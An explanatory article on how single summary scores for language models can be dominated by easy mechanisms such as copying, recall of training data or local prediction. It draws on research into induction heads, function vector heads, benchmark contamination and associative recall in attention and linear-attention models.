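# Summary capability scores dominated by one easy mechanism, and what they hide

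## What does it mean for one mechanism to dominate a score?

Researchers usually report what an AI system can do with a summary metric, a single number that averages or sums performance over many test items, pieces of text or tasks. Readers take this number as evidence of a target capability, such as reasoning or writing software. The inference goes wrong when much of the score comes from an easy mechanism, a simpler process that raises the score without the target capability. For example, a model may copy a phrase from earlier in the text, guess from the wording of the answer options, or reproduce a solution from its training data. An easy mechanism dominates a metric when it accounts for most of the metric's level, of its change over time, or of the gap between two models.

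Psychologists described this problem long before language models existed. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) calls it "construct-irrelevant easiness". Clues in a question's format, or material a candidate already knows, let people answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. A musician who has practised a piece for years will do well if it appears in a sight-reading exam, but the examiner will learn little about their sight-reading. Tests of AI systems add a problem of scale, because one score may average millions of predictions that nobody will inspect individually.

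### Basic terms

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probability. The cross-entropy loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. The usual summary metric during training is the average loss over a large body of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the same uncertainty. One small model trained in *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) had an average loss of 2.40 and therefore a perplexity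 of about 11.

Most current language models contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position and give each earlier token its own weight. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, so once a text has mentioned "Tim Rice", a second "Tim" makes "Rice" more likely. Researchers test how much a score depends on a component by ablation, which means disabling the component, running the same test again and comparing the results. They can also follow a score through training with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, saved a checkpoint every 100 training steps, often enough to show whether a score rose gradually or suddenly.

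A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it more exactly as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In the benchmark GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric counts answers that match the reference exactly, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. People easily confuse the metric with the phenomenon, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that evaluators who do so can no longer ask whether the metric was a good choice. *Measuring what Matters* also reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 61.2 percent target a composite of several abilities, so most total scores average over different abilities even when no shortcut is involved.

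### Shares of a score

To work out how much of a score one mechanism supplies, an evaluator divides the test into slices. A slice is a subset of items or tokens that a stated rule picks out and that the evaluator scores separately, for example all questions whose answer appears somewhere in the prompt. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses the word in much the same sense, for groups of samples that share conditions such as task type or output format. If the slices do not overlap and together cover the whole test, the metric M is a weighted sum:

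M = Σ wₖ mₖ

Here mₖ is the average score on slice k, and wₖ is that slice's fraction of all the items, so the weights add up to one. Now let M differ between two checkpoints, or between two models, on the same test. The share of the difference that belongs to slice k is

shareₖ = wₖ × Δmₖ / ΔM

where Δ stands for the difference between the two values. The shares of all slices add up to one. A single share can exceed one or fall below zero, because slices can move in opposite directions, and when the total has not moved at all the formula has no value. For the level of a score there is a simpler ratio, wₖmₖ / M.

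Arora and colleagues used this formula to compare attention models with models built on gated convolutions, a design that needs less compute and mixes tokens through fixed filters. Their slice held tokens that completed a pair seen earlier in the same passage, if that pair was rare in the training data. It contained 6.4 percent of the tokens and accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between the two designs. They computed the shares from the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, because perplexities don't average correctly across tokens. In the small attention model, perplexity was 2.16 on the slice and 12.45 elsewhere, which gives a weighted average of about 11.8, but the overall perplexity was 11.01. The corresponding losses of 0.77 and 2.52 average to 2.41, which matches the overall loss to within rounding.

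Level and gap need separate treatment because a slice that contributes little to the level can account for most of the gap. In the comparison with a gated-convolution model called H3, the slice made up less than 5 percent of either model's total loss but 88 percent of the difference between them. It would have seemed negligible to anyone who looked only at the level. The sources of a score's change over time can be different again. Şahin and colleagues found that the sudden rise of a standard score for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, comes mainly from copying.

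The weights in a summary score deserve as much suspicion as the scores, and people sometimes set them unintentionally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a common scale to many benchmark averages, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions stay the same. In an average loss, the weights depend on what the text contains. In the training data of Şahin and colleagues, copying the continuation of an earlier token pair could supply the right answer at 31.7 percent of positions, so copying can affect the loss at nearly a third of the positions averaged, whether or not anyone thinks it should count that much.

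A slice marks only where an easy mechanism could supply the answer, and a model may have reached the same answer by the harder route. To attribute a share of the score to the easy mechanism, an evaluator needs further evidence, such as an ablation or a mechanism-conditioned sub-metric, which is a score computed only where a named mechanism cannot, or must, supply the answer.

### Three models, two errors

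Suppose three models take a test in which an easy mechanism can solve 80 percent of the items and the other 20 percent require the target capability.

| Model | Easy slice (weight 0.8) | Target slice (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 10 | 78 |
| B | 85 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 97.5 | 10 | 80 |

Model A's total is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 10, or 76 + 2. Model C scores two points higher, all from the easy slice. If C is the successor to A, a developer who watches the total will announce an improvement in the target capability even though it has not changed. We can call this error false progress.

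Models B and C tie at 80, although B scores six times as high on the target slice. Compared with C, B gains ten points in the total from the target slice and loses ten from the easy slice. Concluding from the tie that the two models are equally capable is the opposite error, missed change, in which the target capability changes but the total does not. A small weight has nearly the same effect as this cancellation. If the target slice held 2 percent of the items, a rise from 10 to 60 on that slice would lift the total by only one point, which an evaluator could easily attribute to noise.

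Model B improves on A by two points, as C does, but the target slice accounts for 500 percent of B's gain and the easy slice for minus 400 percent. Shares this extreme are a sign that a small net difference combines two large opposing ones. The easy slice still dominates the level of all three totals, supplying 68 of B's 80 points. A slice's high share of the level therefore does not determine its share of the difference between two models. It does show where the total is most sensitive, because in this test one extra point on the easy slice moves the total four times as far as one extra point on the target slice.

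Something close to false progress has happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. The best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models from different companies could each reproduce the reference solution, or the exact wording of the problem, for some of the tasks. OpenAI concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflected exposure to the problems during training, and stopped reporting the score. It did not calculate what share of the six points came from recall. Its judgement that recall drives the gains is plausible, but nobody has measured whether recall dominates the score as the formula defines it.

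A model's total score can stay the same while its accuracy on individual questions changes considerably. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, stayed at 78.0 percent. But after correction for sampling noise, its accuracy on individual questions had shifted by 4.3 points on average, up on some and down on others, and the worst-hit tenth of the questions had lost 19.7 points.

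Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes the net change, which is the average gain minus the average loss, from the total movement, which is their sum. Across 32 pairings of model and benchmark in these data, Reynolds found a median net change of 0.68 points and a median total movement of 6.78. Part of that movement is noise, but the corrected figures from Zhang and colleagues still have a median of about four points, several times the net change. As far as anyone knows, no easy mechanism causes these shifts. They show only that an average can stay flat while large gains and losses offset each other.

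*The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks using five model families and found that the benchmarks differ widely in how faithfully their overall scores represent performance across subject areas.

### Saturation, contamination and Goodhart's law

Dominance overlaps with several better-known complaints about benchmarks, including saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level yet observed. It reports saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks. Dominance can occur at any score. Models B and C tie with twenty points still available, and a dominated test may still separate models very reliably while measuring the wrong ability.

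Test set contamination, the presence of benchmark items in the training data, creates one easy mechanism, recall. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that included copies of a mathematics test. With about 100 copies, scores reached the ceiling, but they fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Even an uncontaminated test can be open to guessing or copying.

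One mechanism can dominate a score the first time anyone computes it, because ordinary text repeats itself. The score doesn't have to become a target first, as it does under Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces that law to Goodhart's remark that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern generalised the remark to the claim that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

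### Easy for what purpose?

Copying from earlier text is a real skill, and a model is worse if it loses the surname of a person introduced two pages earlier. Arora and colleagues study this kind of recall, and they use their 82 percent figure to identify what designs that need less compute lack. Şahin and colleagues study tasks whose answer does not appear in the prompt, such as naming Cairo for Egypt after the examples Greece–Athens and China–Beijing. When a score is meant to measure that ability, copying is the easy mechanism, and giving credit for it misleads anyone who reads the score as evidence that the model can supply answers missing from the prompt.

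Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning people give a score rather than to the test. In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but essential in a test of the broader ability that American teaching standards call mathematical power. Two evaluators can therefore agree on each mechanism's share of a score and still disagree about whether an easy one dominates, because they want the score to measure different abilities. This is a practical problem for language-model benchmarks, since nearly half of those in the review by Bean and colleagues that define what they measure use a definition that experts contest. Where no agreed definition exists, they suggest that a benchmark's designers at least state what does not count, for instance that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning.

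## What did the standard score for in-context learning measure?

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" in two senses. Usually it means few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which drew attention to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. It can also mean something more general, that a model's loss falls as it gets further into a text and has more earlier material to draw on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this general fall, by comparing the loss at two positions:

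token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Both losses are averages over many texts. Olsson and colleagues subtracted in the opposite order and called the result the "in-context learning score". In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reversed the sign, so that higher is better, and proposed the name "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion with few-shot learning. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary. By the 50th token, a text's language and type are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token passage. The score is attractive because it doesn't require choosing a list of tasks, but, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, it doesn't isolate any particular behaviour.

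Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the score jumped from under 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there. A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and a difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking the geometric mean. Induction heads formed in the same short window. In models with a single layer, they never formed and the score stayed low. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads, or fuzzier versions of them, perform most in-context learning in large models, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect. Later experiments support the link between induction heads and this score much better than the link between induction heads and few-shot learning.

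### How an induction head copies

Suppose each word is one token, and a text contains "green lamp" and then "green" again some lines later. The model can predict "lamp" in three steps.

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" writes information about each token into the position after it. The position of "lamp" now carries the information that "green" came just before.
2. At the second "green", the induction head, which sits in a later layer, searches the earlier positions for one whose preceding token matches the current token. It finds the position of "lamp" and attends to it. Researchers call this prefix matching.
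3. The induction head copies "lamp" forward, which raises the probability of "lamp" as the next token.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. It normally needs two layers, because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by altering the architecture so that each position automatically carried some information about the token before it. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier.

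They also disabled heads directly. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the score appeared to come from induction heads. In small models with the usual additional layers, the results were suggestive. They had no complete ablations for their full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so they relied mainly on the fact that the heads and the jump in the score appeared at the same time. They noted that some other change during that period could have produced both.

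Olsson and colleagues compared each token's loss before and after the jump on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Most of the changes involved repeated text. Prediction of the last token of "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times, improved greatly. Prediction of "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" got worse, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The models had therefore gained a tendency to repeat earlier text even where the text went on differently. This tendency improved prediction on average because most repeated beginnings do continue in the same way.

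After the jump, the score was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, although the large model predicted tokens better at every position. Olsson and colleagues listed this among their "unexplained curiosities". Large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and because the score is the difference between the losses at positions 50 and 500, any advantage that is equally large at both positions cancels out. If a small model has losses of 3.4 and 3.0 at the two positions and a large one has 2.4 and 2.0, both score 0.4. Reducing the loss further is probably harder when it is already low, so Olsson and colleagues warned that models with the same score do not necessarily use the same mechanisms.

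### Heads that encode the task

An abstractive task is one whose answer does not appear in the prompt, so a model cannot solve it by copying. In the earlier example, the model has to name Egypt's capital after seeing Greece–Athens and China–Beijing. To do this, it must infer the relation from the examples and apply it to something it learned in training. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) looked for the attention heads that carry the inferred relation. The procedure for a head a and a task t is as follows.

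1. Run the model on many intact prompts for the task, and average the head's output at the last token. Call this average āᵗ.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that Greece may now stand next to Beijing. Run the model on this corrupted prompt, p̃, and note the probability it gives to the correct answer y.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again with the head's output replaced by āᵗ, and note the probability of y once more.

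The head's function vector score is the gain in probability:

S_FV(a | p̃) = f(p̃ | a := āᵗ)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here f(·)[y] is the probability the model assigns to y. Researchers average the score over many prompts and tasks. The shuffled examples no longer demonstrate the relation, so a large gain means that the head's average output supplies task information that the prompt now lacks. The highest-scoring heads are called function vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

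Todd and colleagues built function vectors from only ten attention heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They then gave the model queries without any examples. Adding the matching function vector to the model's internal state raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5 percent to 57.5 percent. They counted only queries that GPT-J had answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt, so the vector recovered more than half of the few-shot performance. A function vector triggers a procedure but does not contain the answers, so facts such as the capital of Egypt still had to come from the model.

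Induction heads have a simpler test. Yin and Steinhardt generated 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, repeated them as r′₁ to r′₅₀, and added up the attention that a head paid from each repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time:

S_I(a, r) = Σᵢ₌₁⁵⁰ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁)

Dividing by the head's total attention gives a value between 0 and 1, which is then averaged over 1,000 random sequences. The induction score measures where a head attends, while the function vector score measures how its output affects an answer.

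### Two scores, opposite results

Yin and Steinhardt compared both kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They used 26 tasks to find function vector heads and another 19 to test what happened when they disabled heads. Each test prompt contained ten examples and a query.

They counted the top 2 percent of heads on each score as induction heads or function vector heads, which is about 20 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 6.9B. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. Still, in most models, function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector score. This may be partly because many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

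Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts. This removes whatever the head contributed about the specific prompt. They disabled between 1 and 20 percent of all heads this way, and equal numbers of random heads for comparison. Removing the heads with the highest function vector scores reduced few-shot accuracy most, especially in larger models. Removing those with the highest induction scores also reduced accuracy more than removing random heads. The effects of removing the two kinds of heads became more similar as more heads were disabled, but the two sets also overlapped more.

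They therefore repeated the experiment "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they kept every head in the top 2 percent by function vector score, and when they removed function vector heads, they kept the top 2 percent by induction score. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still reduced it substantially. Most of the earlier drop from removing induction heads had apparently come from heads that rank high on both scores.

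The token-loss difference, measured on 10,000 texts from a public collection called the Pile, showed the opposite pattern. In models above roughly 345 million parameters, removing induction heads with exclusion lowered it more than removing function vector heads did. A researcher who relied on this score would have picked the heads that matter less for few-shot learning.

Both findings depend on model size. In models below about 160 million parameters, neither ablation changed the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did. In larger models, the gap between the two ablations' effects on this score shrank as model size increased. In the smallest model, Pythia 70M, ablating either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. Copying dominates the token-loss difference in small attention-only models, where nearly all of the score depends on induction heads. For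 larger models, the ablations show that induction heads matter more to the score than function vector heads do, but not what share of it either kind accounts for.

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison favours function vector heads because these are identified by their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, whereas induction heads are identified by their attention pattern on random text. Although the heads are tested on different tasks from those used to select them, heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers are still likely to matter for few-shot accuracy. This advantage does not affect the comparison between induction heads and random heads, and it cannot explain why function vector heads matter less for the token-loss difference.

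The exclusion rule also leaves some of the correlation in place, since it spares only the top 2 percent. Removing a fifth of all heads by induction score still removes many with fairly high function vector scores. That should make induction heads look more important than they are, which makes it more striking that removing them from the larger models has about the same effect as removing random heads.

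Removing a whole group of heads can have little effect even when individual heads matter, because their effects can cancel. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, divided candidate function vector heads into "writers", which support the correct answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. In Pythia 410M, on a task with a hidden rule, removing the writers reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both groups left the preference almost unchanged. Wang did not examine induction heads with low function vector scores, so opposing effects could also explain why removing those heads together has about the same effect as removing random heads.

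### Why the subtraction misses function vector heads

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ablations on three models with about 3 billion parameters each. One had a standard design, one began shallow and gained depth during training by duplicating its layers, and one applied some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

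Kapl and colleagues also plotted the damage by position in the text, with 9 percent of heads disabled. Removing function vector heads raised the loss early on, after which the damage largely levelled off. The damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position, presumably because a longer text offers more earlier passages to copy from. This may explain why the score registers induction heads better than function vector heads. If an ablation adds 0.3 nats to the loss at both position 50 and position 500, the score stays the same, although the model has become worse at both. If it adds 0.1 nats at position 50 and 0.3 at position 500, the score falls by 0.2. A mechanism that helps as much at the 50th token as at the 500th therefore contributes nothing to the score.

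Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. The model that reused its layers had a higher loss than the standard model even at the end of the text, but it got a better token-loss difference because its loss fell further between early and late positions. It also solved more grade-school math problems when given examples, so it may well use context better, but the score alone could not show whether the larger drop came from better use of context or from worse predictions at early positions.

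Both unusual designs relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, even for few-shot tasks. A model's design and training therefore partly determine how much its few-shot learning depends on induction heads.

### The evidence that induction heads matter after all

The strongest contrary evidence comes from two models larger or newer than any in Yin and Steinhardt's set, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy directly, so a poor choice of score cannot account for their results. One task was to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they were random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3 percent of the time. After mean ablation of the 1 percent of heads with the strongest prefix matching, about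 ten heads, accuracy fell to 59.7 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. This drop of nearly 32 percentage points was the largest that a 1 percent ablation caused. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 85.9 percent.

Removing induction heads also hurt performance on tasks that a model cannot solve by finding an identical item among the examples. Crosbie and Shutova had Llama-3-8B sort word pairs, such as a fruit with an animal, into four classes with arbitrary labels. With 20 examples, removing induction heads lowered accuracy from 78.3 to 55.2 percent, while removing random heads lowered it only to 76.5 percent. On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much ten examples improved performance compared with none. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, removing induction heads eliminated 63.8 percent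 of that improvement, and removing random heads eliminated 11.8 percent.

Yin and Steinhardt reply that the two kinds of head are correlated. Crosbie and Shutova selected heads by prefix matching alone, so their ablations may have removed heads that also carry information about the task. Yin and Steinhardt saw the same excess over random removal in their own models until they introduced exclusion. However, they did not run that control on Llama-3-8B or on the letter and word patterns, so their explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

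In a further experiment, Crosbie and Shutova blocked only the heads' attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier, rather than disabling whole heads. Accuracy on the pattern tasks usually fell about as far as it did under full ablation, which they took as evidence that the heads contribute through the induction pattern itself. But the blocked tokens included the examples' labels, and Todd and colleagues found that function vector heads attend mainly to the examples' answers, so blocking that attention could disable either induction or the function vector mechanism.

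The choice of task probably explains part of the disagreement. The labels "Foo" and "Bar" already appear in the prompt, so a head that matches a new case to a similar example can copy the right label. It cannot do this when asked for the capital of Egypt, because the answer is not in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged that other mechanisms might contribute alongside induction heads, which their experiments could not rule out.

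Training experiments also give mixed results. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added short repeated sequences of random tokens to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Induction heads became more active, but few-shot results did not reliably improve. At the largest size, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple function-like tasks. Removing the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer still hurt performance more than removing random heads. This is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's findings, because none of these models exceeded 1 billion parameters.

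Even the division into two kinds of head may be too simple. Some heads continue an abstract pattern such as A-B-A whatever words fill the slots. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites an earlier finding that these "symbolic induction heads" are largely the same heads that produce function vectors (correlation 0.82). Its own experiment, on Google's Gemma 2-2B, supports only a partial equivalence. When the prompt contained no examples, adding a function vector raised accuracy from 1 to 86 percent on A-B-A patterns and from 11 to 89 percent on A-B-B patterns. With the symbolic induction heads disabled, the vector still produced the full gain on A-B-B but raised accuracy on A-B-A to only 65 percent.

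### Two routes for copying

Copying also involves more than one mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name. To find concept heads, Feucht and colleagues used words that span several tokens, as "waxwing" may be split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output just before the model would repeat the word, inserted it into a prompt where the word had not appeared, and checked whether the word's second token became more likely. A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has produced "w" probably carries the whole word.

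With its main token heads disabled, Llama 2 7B could no longer repeat nonsense, but it could still translate lists of words. With only its main concept heads disabled, it repeated nonsense as well as before but did worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms. It could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, because either group of heads can copy them. When Feucht and colleagues disabled 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it. Llama-3-8B, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as a shorter expression with the same meaning. Two other models gave similar results on the word lists, though removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia 6.9B.

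Concept heads overlap somewhat with function vector heads. In each of the two Llama models, one head ranked first on both scores, although the overall correlation was weak. The two groups have different roles in translation. Inserting concept head outputs from another prompt changed which word the model translated, while inserting function vector head outputs changed the language of the answer.

The usual induction score uses random tokens, which form no meaningful words, so it mainly detects heads that use the token route. Disabling those heads can leave the concept route working, so the resulting drop in a loss-based score may understate how much of that score comes from copying.

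## What does average prediction loss hide about recall and long documents?

The token-loss difference gives a lot of weight to copying, whereas the plain average loss gives too little to recalling distant information. Every token counts equally in the average, but only a few depend heavily on something said much earlier in the text. A model can therefore be far worse than another at retrieving distant information while its average loss is the same or better. Judging long-document skills by average loss risks missing a real change in them.

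### How much context does the next token need?

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, measured how much preceding text a model needs to predict the next token. They picked random positions in government reports, meeting transcripts, book chapters and shorter texts, and first gave the model only the 32 tokens before each one. Then they added earlier tokens in steps until the model ranked the actual next token first, with a probability at least 20 percentage points above that of the second-ranked token. In texts of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80 percent of predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gave similar results.

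That percentage covers only predictions that the models made correctly and confidently with the full text. Vakilian and colleagues filtered out the rest so that they would not mistake a model's weaknesses for a property of language. The filter is reasonable, but it discards positions where several continuations are plausible or where the answer lies far back and the model fails to find it. Across all tokens, the share that needs only local text may well be lower. In a second test, they measured how much text a model needs before its probabilities for all the likely candidates, not just its top choice, come close to those it gives with the full text. Short context was still enough in many cases, but fewer than in the first test. Under the strictest criterion, a sizeable group of positions needed nearly the full text, mainly in the shorter texts.

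An earlier study, *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), seems to contradict this. It ran three long-context models on six books and doubled the amount of preceding text they could use, starting from lengths between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens. In 14 of 15 settings, more than 40 percent of tokens became more probable. However, between 35 and 46 percent became less probable, so most of the changes cancelled out. When Yi-6B's context doubled from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, predictions improved for 45.8 percent of tokens and worsened for 39.8 percent, and the average loss fell by only 0.013 nats.

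The two studies count different things. If a token's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.91 when the context doubles, Hu and colleagues count that as a gain, but Vakilian and colleagues would count the token as predictable from nearby text. A stricter threshold for gains gives a figure much closer to that of Vakilian and colleagues. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than 10 percent of tokens in government reports gained more than 2 nats from distant text, meaning their probability rose more than sevenfold. Distant text seems to help many tokens slightly and a few tokens a lot. Hu and colleagues found that nouns and adjectives gain most, and that gains tend to be larger where the added text repeats the phrase the model is completing.

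A model trained mostly on locally predictable tokens may also favour locally plausible words when it writes. Vakilian and colleagues tested this with a method that detects where distant text matters and raises the probability of the words that text supports. On questions about stories, the method raised LLaMA-3-8B's score for word overlap with the reference answer from 24.0 to 32.0. The model had evidently extracted more information from the story than its ordinary answers showed.

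### The gap that one slice explained in 2023

Arora and colleagues had already shown that the 6.4 percent of tokens that complete a rare repeated pair explained 82 percent of the average gap between attention and gated-convolution models. They call these tokens AR hits, after associative recall, which means retrieving something mentioned earlier from a partial cue. A pair counts as rare if it appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data. This limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can complete from what it learned in training, without looking back.

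The calculation for one pair of models shows how a gap can come entirely from such a slice. An attention model with 125 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.16 on AR hits and 11.01 overall. Hyena, a gated-convolution model with 158 million parameters, had 5.00 and 11.60. The slice's share of the gap in loss is

share = 0.064 × ln(5.00 / 2.16) / ln(11.60 / 11.01) = 0.0537 / 0.0522 ≈ 1

Hyena was slightly better on all other tokens, with a perplexity of 12.28 against 12.45. The other percentages in the paper don't follow exactly from its rounded perplexities. Arora and colleagues put the share between 66 and 100 percent for the gated-convolution models of about this size and twice this size. It was only about 40 percent for a model with long convolutions but no gating, because that model also did worse on all other tokens.

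Increasing model size did not make up for the deficit. An attention model with 70 million parameters reached a perplexity of 2.41 on AR hits, while a Hyena model twenty times as large reached 3.43. In overall perplexity, the better gated-convolution models trailed attention by less than one point at 125 million parameters and above, which a reader could easily mistake for a small, general difference in quality.

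The result surprised researchers because gated-convolution models had scored perfectly on artificial recall tests. Each text in those tests had only one query, always at the same position, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires many lookups, at varying distances, among thousands of possible words. Attention compares the current token with every earlier one, so it finds a match wherever it is. A model with fixed filters must be much larger to cover all the possible distances. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder test with many queries per text, which reproduced the gap.

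### A better average with worse recall

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, applied the same definition to linear-attention models, a newer and efficient family. Standard attention, also called softmax attention, keeps a separate record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. Linear attention compresses all earlier tokens into a table of fixed size. They trained one softmax model and four linear-attention models, each with about 340 million parameters, on educational web pages and tested them on 16 million tokens of similar text.

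Only 1.7 percent of these tokens were AR hits, about a quarter of the earlier figure. One reason is that web pages of this kind contain less repetition than the Pile, the mixed collection that Arora and colleagues used. Another is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Switching to the older tokenizer raised the share to 2.4 percent, and also switching to a reduced version of the Pile raised it to 4.3 percent. The weight of recall in an average loss therefore depends on choices of text and tokenizer that most people who read the number never hear about.

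Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), one of the linear models, had a lower loss than softmax attention on ordinary tokens but a higher loss on AR hits. The last column of the table below multiplies each difference in loss by the slice's share of tokens.

| Slice | Share of tokens | KDA loss minus softmax loss (nats) | Effect on the average (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR hits, earlier pair fewer than 512 tokens back | 1.42% | +0.07 | +0.001 |
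| AR hits, earlier pair 512 or more tokens back | 0.29% | +0.33 | +0.001 |
| All other tokens | 98.29% | −0.02 | −0.020 |
| All tokens | 100% | −0.018 | −0.018 |

Anyone choosing between KDA and the softmax model by average loss would pick KDA, which has worse recall. KDA's average loss is about 0.018 nats lower, a gap too large for rounding in the published figures to reverse. On distant AR hits, however, the softmax model gives the correct token about 1.4 times as much probability as KDA does. This deficit adds only a thousandth of a nat to KDA's average loss, while KDA's tiny advantage on the other 98 percent of tokens lowers it by twenty times as much.

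The other three linear models had a higher loss than softmax attention on both kinds of token, but recall explains little of the gap in average loss. Based on the rounded figures, AR hits account for roughly 7 percent of the gap for DeltaNet and about 16 percent for Gated Linear Attention. In a 2023 breakdown by slice, recall accounted for most of the average gap. In these newer comparisons, the gap mostly reflects other differences, and its size would give an evaluator no reason to suspect a recall problem.

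Lindqvist and Orvieto measured loss on rare words at their second appearance, at least 512 tokens after the first. When the word followed the same token as before, KDA's loss was 0.52 nats higher than that of softmax attention. When it followed a different token, the difference was only 0.02 nats. KDA's main weakness at this distance is therefore the exact matching that induction heads perform. It uses looser connections to the earlier text almost as well as softmax attention does.

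Ordinary questions can also hide this weakness. On a set of trivia questions with a supporting document, softmax attention answered 44.0 percent correctly and KDA 42.7 percent. When Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the question with the four words that came just before the answer in the document, softmax attention rose to 83.6 percent and KDA only to 69.8 percent. Lindqvist and Orvieto also replaced the answer in the document with random words, to check that the models were reading the document rather than remembering the answer. With the four-word cue, softmax attention reproduced the random words 73.8 percent of the time and KDA 60.3 percent. With the original question, softmax attention did so 16.4 percent of the time and KDA 14.4 percent.

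### What happens when training rewards recall

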